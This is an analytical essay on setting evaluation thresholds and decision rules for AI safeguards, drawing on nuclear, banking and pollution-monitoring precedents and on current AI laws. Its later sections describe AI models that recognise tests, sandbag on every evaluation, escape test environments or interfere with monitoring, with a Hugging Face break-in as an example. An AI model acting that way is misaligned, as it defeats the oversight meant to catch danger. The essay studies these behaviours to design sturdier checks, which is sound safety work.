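The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990. Officials in the affected country rate an event by its effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers that contain radiation, and how many layers of protection failed. The most severe of these ratings sets the event's level, from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The scale is a means of communication and, under the agencies' manual, is not part of countries' formal emergency arrangements.

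That separation mattered in March 2011, after a tsunami cut off cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The Japanese regulator gave the accident a provisional Level 3 in the first hours and Level 4 on 12 March, after an explosion at one reactor. It raised three reactors to Level 5 on 18 March, then rated the whole accident at Level 7, the maximum, on 12 April. The head of the French nuclear safety authority had publicly put it at Level 6 by 15 March.

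The last rating followed an estimate that the plant had released the equivalent of 370,000 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine. Level 7 requires only a few tens of thousands. Most of the release had happened in March, so the rating reached its maximum after releases had already fallen sharply. Someone following the ratings could have thought that the accident had just become much worse.

The Japanese government ordered an evacuation within three kilometres of the Fukushima Daiichi plant on the evening of 11 March 2011 and extended it to 20 kilometres the next day, when the official accident rating was still 4. If evacuation had depended on the rating, officials would have had to estimate the release of radioactive material before moving anyone.

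The International Atomic Energy Agency's action plan of September 2011 called for a review of how countries use the nuclear event scale to communicate. Critics wanted a larger change. Chernobyl released roughly ten times as much radiation as Fukushima, but both are rated 7, the top of the scale. Smythe (2011) proposed replacing it with a logarithmic scale that has no top and is based on the measured release. That would remove much of the judgment from the rating, but someone would still have to measure the release, which took a month at Fukushima.

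### Banks: an index that its subjects can change

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, wanted the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold more capital. To identify these banks, it scores each one on indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial firms, services that would be hard to replace, complexity, and business abroad. A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the total for a sample of large banks, so the final score is a kind of average market share.

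A score of 130 basis points, or 1.3%, puts a bank on the list. The bank must then hold extra capital worth at least 1% of its risk-weighted assets, and the requirement rises in steps as the score passes 230, 330 and so on. Supervisors can also use judgment to change a bank's placement. The Committee soon had to limit the category for hard-to-replace services, because a few banks' dominance in payments and safekeeping gave that category more influence on the scores than the Committee had intended.

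Most of the indicators were year-end figures, and the capital requirement rises in steep steps. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-adjusted assets that cut its score by just over 1%, from 232 to 229, would lower its extra requirement from 1.5% to 1%, which would free $5 billion of capital. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, found that systemically important banks did cut back a range of activities at the end of the year. The effect was stronger among banks that had more to gain and among those whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. These cutbacks can distort the ranking of banks, understate their systemic importance, and leave markets short of services around the New Year.

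The obvious remedy is to measure more often. In July 2023 the US Federal Reserve proposed averaging the indicators over the year and cutting the steps from 0.5 percentage points to 0.1. The Basel Committee also proposed switching to averages in March 2024.

The score has another weakness that averaging does not fix. It measures each bank's share of the total, so it stays the same if every bank increases its risky business by half. An AI threshold that compared each model with its rivals would have the same weakness.

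### The dog and the frisbee

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England made the best-known case for simpler rules in a 2012 speech, *The dog and the frisbee*. Calculating where a frisbee will land takes difficult physics, but a dog can catch one by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. They argued that bank regulation had instead become more complex. The first Basel agreement was 30 pages long, the second 347 and the third 616, and a large bank might need several million calculations to work out its capital ratio.

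They then compared two measures on about 100 of the world's largest banks, using data from the end of 2006, just before the crisis. The simple measure was the *leverage ratio*, a bank's capital divided by its total assets. The complex one, the *risk-weighted ratio*, weighted each asset by its estimated risk. The leverage ratio helped distinguish the banks that later failed from those that survived, but the risk-weighted ratio did not do so reliably.

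Haldane and Madouros explain this partly by overfitting. A formula with many adjustable parts can match the quirks of past data and then predict badly. The rarer the event, the less data there is to set those parts correctly. In investment, for example, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) estimated that a standard method of choosing the best mix of 25 assets would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat splitting the money equally among them. Complex rules also give banks more places to look for loopholes.

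In a 2013 discussion paper, the Basel Committee replied that banks can game a simple rule too. A leverage ratio requires the same capital for $100 million of government bonds as for $100 million of risky loans. If it were the only rule, a bank could swap the bonds for the loans, take on far more risk and still comply. The leverage ratio had a good record before 2008, but regulators in many countries were not using it as a limit at the time, so that record does not establish how it would perform as the main target. The Committee adopted it as a backstop and kept the risk-weighted ratio.

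Later evidence from the Bank of England supports using a few simple thresholds rather than a single measure or an elaborate formula. In *The more the merrier?*, Buckmann and colleagues (2021) applied simple thresholds to banks' figures from 2005 and 2006. When the thresholds were set to catch the same high proportion of the banks that later failed, combining a leverage ratio, a risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding produced fewer false alarms than using any one of them alone. Each threshold could also be less strict. For anyone writing rules, this result is stronger than the comparison in the speech, because regulators can use more than one measure.

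### How far the comparison with AI goes

Developers have even less data than bank regulators did. Smith and colleagues could check a score against nearly 200,000 sets of observations, and Vessey and colleagues had about 100 hurricane landfalls with complete data. Nobody has a comparable record of severe loss of control of AI, only smaller incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Any precise weights in an index of that danger would be guesses, so there is good reason to avoid a complicated formula.

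Haldane and Madouros could show that leverage was a good choice of measure because they knew which banks had failed. Their result is not a reason to trust any particular simple measure for AI. Without failures to compare, nobody can tell whether the time horizon predicts danger well, as the leverage ratio did for banks, or misses much of it, as wind speed does for hurricanes. Using several measures is safer when we don't know, provided that they would not all miss the same danger.

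Other fields also work with hazards that are stable over time. The pulse rate that signals trouble in a patient this year will signal trouble next year, but a new generation of AI models may get the same score as earlier models while having new abilities. AI evaluators can keep their original measurements, as EPA does, so that they can restate old results when a threshold changes. They would need to store complete records of test runs, and developers would need to keep old models available for retesting.

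Unlike hurricanes, some hazards are produced by people who can reduce them when they are being measured. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to study American areas where the official monitors ran only one day in six. The air was worse on unmonitored days, and cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days. Together with the banks' year-end adjustments, this suggests that a regulator should not let developers know exactly when a measurement will count or which version of a model it will cover. The regulator could measure on unannounced dates, or use results from throughout training and internal use.

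Even banks are an imperfect guide here, because an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which a bank's loan book cannot do. Simple rules lose part of their advantage when the hazard can learn them.

The lesson from Fukushima applies to AI with fewer reservations. Officials could evacuate people because cooling had failed, without knowing how much radiation would escape. OpenAI similarly restricted internal work with Astra in August 2026 before deciding on a rating. Urgent measures should depend on signs that staff can observe quickly, and a careful judgment of severity can follow.

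Triggers for AI safeguards can set lead time the way storm surge warnings do, based on how long the response takes. The lead time has to be longer than the two days that are enough for people to drive inland, because building a secure system takes longer.

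## Combining several signals in one decision rule

Someone with several measurements of an AI model has to choose whether to add them up, act on the most extreme one, or combine both rules. A nurse using NEWS2 combines both, adding up points for a patient's vital signs but also calling for a review if one sign is extreme. The Air Quality Index reports only the worst pollutant.

| Rule | When the safeguard applies |
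|---|---|
| Any | At least one signal crosses its threshold. |
| All | Every signal crosses its threshold. |
| A set number | Enough signals cross, such as two out of three. |
| Points total | The signals' weighted points add up to more than a limit. |
| Total with an override | The total passes the limit, or one signal is extreme. |
| Staged | A cheap screen flags the model, and then a fuller test does too. |

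### How often each rule is wrong

Suppose an evaluator has three tests for the same danger. Each catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, a dangerous model passes all three tests 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so a rule that requires only one flag catches 99.2% of dangerous models. It also flags 27.1% of safe models, because only 72.9% (0.9³) pass all three. Requiring all three flags reduces false alarms to 0.1% of safe models but catches only 51.2% of dangerous ones. Requiring two flags catches 89.6% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 2.8% of safe ones, which is better than a single test on both measures.

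Real tests tend to err on the same models. In the middle column below, all three tests return the same result half the time and err independently the rest of the time, which gives any two of them a correlation of 0.5. Each cell shows the share of dangerous models caught, then the share of safe models wrongly flagged.

| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
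| Any | 99.2%, 27.1% | 89.6%, 18.6% | 80%, 10% |
| Two of three | 89.6%, 2.8% | 84.8%, 6.4% | 80%, 10% |
| All | 51.2%, 0.1% | 65.6%, 5.1% | 80%, 10% |

When the tests' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the "any" rule misses thirteen times as many dangerous models as it would if the errors were independent. If the errors are identical, the second and third tests add no information.

The relevant correlation is between the tests' errors, measured separately among dangerous models and among safe ones. Good tests will agree across a mix of dangerous and safe models because they all detect the danger, so agreement alone doesn't make the extra tests redundant. Three similar question-and-answer tests probably belong near the right-hand column, because one weak set-up could spoil all three.

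The choice of rule also depends on how common dangerous models are. In an earlier example, safeguards costing $2 billion were worth applying once the chance of danger passed 4%. If 5% of the models under test are dangerous and errors are independent, a model with exactly one flag has only a 2% chance of being dangerous, because single flags are common among safe models. With two flags the chance is 43%, so the developer should wait for the second flag before applying safeguards. If 10% of models are dangerous, a model with exactly one flag has a 4.2% chance of being dangerous, which is just above the threshold, so the "any" rule is better. Nobody knows what share of models is dangerous, and people who argue about the rule may be disagreeing about that share.

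Cheaper responses need less evidence. If spending $100 million on extra testing and restricted access would prevent a tenth of a $100 billion loss, the spending is worthwhile at a 1% chance of danger, and one flag is enough in either case. A developer can therefore use an "any" rule for cheap measures and a stricter rule for expensive ones.

Counting flags treats every test as equally informative. A flag from a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones multiplies the odds of danger by eight. A flag from a weaker test that catches 60% and wrongly flags 30% only doubles them. Three weak flags are therefore as strong evidence as one flag from the better test (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), so evaluators could give three points for the better test and one for each weak test. Those weights would be guesses, though, because evaluators have almost no models they know to be dangerous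 on which to measure how often each test catches them.

When a danger requires several abilities, a model that lacks one of them cannot carry out the operation. An "all" rule therefore triggers safeguards only when the tests detect every ability, but this compounds the tests' errors. If a model has all three abilities an operation requires and each test detects its ability 80% of the time, the tests will detect all three only about half the time. It is safer to apply the safeguards unless the developer can show that at least one of the abilities is missing.

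Staged testing also works like an "all" rule, because a model faces safeguards only if both stages flag it. Suppose a regulator has 100 models to check, of which five are dangerous. A full test costs $2 million per model, and a quick screen costs $20,000. If the screen catches 99% of dangerous models and flags 20% of safe ones, about 24 models go on to full tests, and testing costs about $50 million instead of $200 million. If the full tests catch 90% of the dangerous models that reach them, the two stages together catch 89%. If the screen caught only 80%, the two stages would catch 72%. A screen should therefore miss very few dangerous models, even if it produces many false alarms, because a false alarm leads only to a full test.

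### What the law measures

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as a screen. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk, official text as of July 2026), a general-purpose model can count as having "systemic risk" in two ways. It can have high-impact capabilities, which regulators assess with tools such as benchmarks, or the European Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, but its developer can argue that it is an exception.

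Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria the Commission must consider when it designates a model itself. They include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The criteria have no weights and no pass mark. Under recital 111, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission makes "an overall assessment". It can therefore designate a small model with an unusual ability, but a developer cannot work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

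Developers of designated models must assess and reduce the risks, and the EU's code of practice sets out how they can do so. The code lists capabilities and propensities, and also covers conditions of use, such as the tools a model can access, how closely people oversee it and how many people use it. Loss of control is one of four risks that every company signing the code must assess. Each company defines its own risk tiers, which it must base mainly on capabilities and may supplement with propensities. The code also allows lighter tests at set points during development, ahead of a full assessment before release. The combined rule therefore applies a numerical screen first and then the company's own thresholds.

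California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue over $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, so the heavier duties follow an "all" rule, under which a developer must exceed both thresholds. Revenue is a fair guide to which companies can afford the work, but a poor guide to which models are dangerous. A company that spent billions of dollars of investors' money on a powerful model would escape the heavier duties if its revenue in the previous year was below $500 million.

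The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines a compute threshold with a list of traits. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department had staff and clear rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives examples of these traits: helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions.

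Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, points out that the bill lists six such traits and that any one is enough to trigger the ban. One is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors have said that current models can automate research and hack into computers, so by their own account the ban would cover products already on sale.

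That objection is right about the wording, though the sponsors do want to stop the most advanced work for now and may not regard this as a false alarm. The traits are still a poor way to tell models apart. If tests for six traits each wrongly flagged 10% of safe models, and the errors were independent, a rule triggered by any one test would flag 47% of safe models. That might be tolerable if a flag led to more testing, but under the bill it would lead to a ban, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" covering only AI systems that build better AI systems. It would avoid the problem of six overlapping tests but would still need a measurable definition of that one ability.

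The White House Accord has no capability threshold. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Six companies signed it in September 2026 and agreed on deadlines in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each will form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and will have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one aim of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

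None of these deadlines had arrived by early December, and the accord does not say when the auditors must finish their work. Each company will set its own standards, so six companies could adopt six different triggers and all comply. They could do better by agreeing on one list of incidents that must lead to a pause, such as unexpected access to outside systems, which an auditor can look for in the records.

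### Compute as the first screen

Compute is useful as a first screen because it is easy to count and available before training begins. A model also cannot lower it by deliberately underperforming, as it could with its score on any capability test.

The main argument against a fixed compute threshold is that it goes out of date. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. After three such years, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train with about 4 × 10²³, far below the EU threshold. To keep covering the same level of ability, a regulator would have to cut the threshold by two thirds every year, which would subject more and more small developers to the rule. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, but the July 2026 text still has the original figure.

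A screen also has to account for what happens after training. Training compute is the same whether one copy of a model is running or 1,200 copies are sharing a message board, and whether the model has no internet access or has a company's passwords. The EU can consider such differences under Annex XIII, but only once someone has noticed them.

These weaknesses are a reason to add a second screen. Suppose compute and a quick capability test each caught 90% of dangerous models, and their errors were independent. If a flag from either one triggered full testing, together they would catch 99%. In practice the figure would be lower, because both would tend to miss a small model trained for one dangerous skill.

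### Proposals for better thresholds

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the leaders. A company using it can rely on light measures as long as its model scores below set limits on general benchmarks, scores below separate limits on quick tests of dangerous knowledge or skill, and has no special training on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, the company begins fuller testing. METR leaves the limits blank but advises setting them well below expert level. For example, a company might choose a limit of 50% on a test of laboratory protocols on which human experts scored 79%.

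The fuller tests put the burden of proof on the developer. Staff look for tasks that any model with the dangerous ability could do, then try hard to get the model to do them, using better tools, extra training and teams of agents. If the model still fails, they can rule the ability out. A committee and an outside organisation make the final decision. If they cannot rule the ability out, the company must have the matching safeguards in place or stop development and deployment until it does.

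A company must repeat the process every six months, and whenever a model uses at least four times the *effective compute* of the last one tested. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation. In Anthropic's normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months and the six-month limit comes first. At double that pace, the compute rule would require new tests in under four months. Using both rules is a good idea because tests become more frequent when progress speeds up.

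The template's example benchmarks and reference scores come from 2024 models, so any leading model today would fail the general screen. METR also warns that the later measures may not be adequate for companies developing the most advanced models. For those companies, the screen is mainly useful for avoiding arguments about whether to test.

The template leaves open how high the thresholds for dangerous abilities should be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's proposal is to derive them from the amount of risk people are willing to accept. Suppose a regulator tolerates a one in 10,000 chance per year that a given model causes a catastrophe, and a panel of experts makes these estimates for models without extra safeguards:

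| Score on a test of sabotage | Estimated chance of catastrophe per year |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 70% | 1 in 1,000 |

The threshold for the first safeguards is then 50%. If those safeguards reduce the risk tenfold, the next threshold is 70%. This method makes the value judgment public and separates it from the technical estimate, so people can dispute one without disputing the other. But if the experts are wrong by a factor of ten, the right threshold moves by 20 points. The tolerance also has to allow for the number of models, because twenty models that each just met it would together carry a risk of about one in 500 a year.

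*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes limiting a system's agency, which capability tests leave out. It divides agency into three parts: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without human input, and how persistently it pursues a goal when it meets obstacles. Each part would be measured with a *probe*, a simple formula trained to read a property from the model's internal activity. A matching adjustment to that activity would then turn the property up or down. Regulators could set low limits for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, and a ceiling for all systems.

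The idea is attractive for judging loss-of-control risk, because two models with equal hacking skill may differ greatly in how persistently they try to get past an obstacle. Reading a model's internal activity might also reveal a tendency that it hides in its answers. But Boddy and Joseph have not yet shown that the probes work, and they say the approach needs testing across different uses and kinds of agent. A developer could also train a model until the probe gave a low reading without changing what the model did, and anyone who stole the model could turn the slider back up. For now, a high reading would be a good reason to test a model further, but a low reading should not exempt it from any requirement.

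### A worked design

The numbers in this example rule for loss of control are invented. Full testing starts when the upper end of the range for a model's 50% time horizon reaches ten hours. That is two doublings below the best models' 40 hours, or about seven months behind them at the recent rate of doubling. Because a model with uneven abilities may have a short time horizon, testing also starts if the model fails METR-style quick checks for any of four abilities. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would give evaluators time to finish testing.

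Each of the four abilities has its own threshold, set low enough to leave time to build the safeguards. If a model crosses one threshold, the developer restricts access to it, monitors it more closely and runs further tests. If it crosses two, or reaches a higher "extreme" level on any one ability, the developer applies the full safeguards by moving the model's files to a more secure system and having a person approve every outside connection. If the secure system is not ready, the model stays out of use.

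Incidents override the scores. If a model gets out of its test environment or interferes with its monitoring, staff stop the activity at once, and the full safeguards apply until an independent reviewer has established the cause. Similarly, a bill in the House of Representatives that followed the Hugging Face break-in would let the Homeland Security secretary slow or shut down a model that tried to conceal its capabilities or evade a shutdown order.

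Finally, if a measurement fails, the design treats the ability as past its threshold by default. A measurement fails if the test has become too easy for the model, if the model recognises the test in most runs, or if it does clearly better at the same kind of work for customers than on the test. An outside evaluator decides whether a result is valid.

| Measure | Threshold | Extreme level | Even model | Jagged model |
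|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of 50% time horizon | 10 hours | none | 30 hours | 7 hours |
| Breaking into protected systems | 60 | 80 | 62 | 86 |
| Running a long operation without help | 60 | 80 | 61 | 35 |
| Avoiding notice | 40 | 60 | 37 | no valid result |
| Carrying out AI research | 60 | 80 | 56 | 24 |

The even model goes straight to full testing because of its time horizon. It narrowly crosses two thresholds, so it gets the full safeguards. A slightly lower score on either test would have meant only the lighter ones, so the evaluator should repeat any test where the score is within the margin of error of the threshold.

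The jagged model's time horizon would not have triggered any testing, but its result on the quick hacking check does. Its full hacking score is extreme, which is enough to require the full safeguards. The model also recognised the test of avoiding notice in most runs, so that ability counts as a crossing by default. If its hacking score had been 70, this default would have supplied the second crossing. A rule that averaged the valid scores and used a threshold of 50 would have caught the even model, at 54, but missed the jagged one, at 48.

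To estimate how often this design would fail, suppose each of the four tests flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, with independent errors. Leaving aside extreme scores and incidents, a rule requiring at least two flags would catch 97% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. If the first stage sends 95% of dangerous models for full testing, the whole process catches 92%. Of the 8% it misses, about five percentage points are models that never reached the full tests, so lowering the bar for starting those tests is probably the easiest improvement. If the four tests had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the process would catch only 84%.

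The rule could also fail in ways these figures leave out. A model that scored 59, 59, 39 and 59 would cross no threshold, yet its abilities might be dangerous in combination. Counting a score within five points of a threshold as half a crossing would flag this model, but also more safe ones. A model might also become dangerous through an ability missing from the list, such as persuading staff to give it access. Its time horizon might trigger full testing, but the four tests would not detect that ability.

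The default for failed measurements will cause false alarms, especially for small developers that cannot afford good tests. A regulator could reduce these by paying for a shared testing service. Dropping the default would be worse, since a developer could then avoid a threshold by running a test badly.

The hardest case is a dangerous model that deliberately underperforms on every test without anyone noticing, which GPT-6 Astra can do when researchers tell it to. All four scores would be low, and only an incident could trigger the safeguards. Someone would then have to recognise the incident and act on it, which OpenAI's on-call staff failed to do before the Hugging Face break-in.
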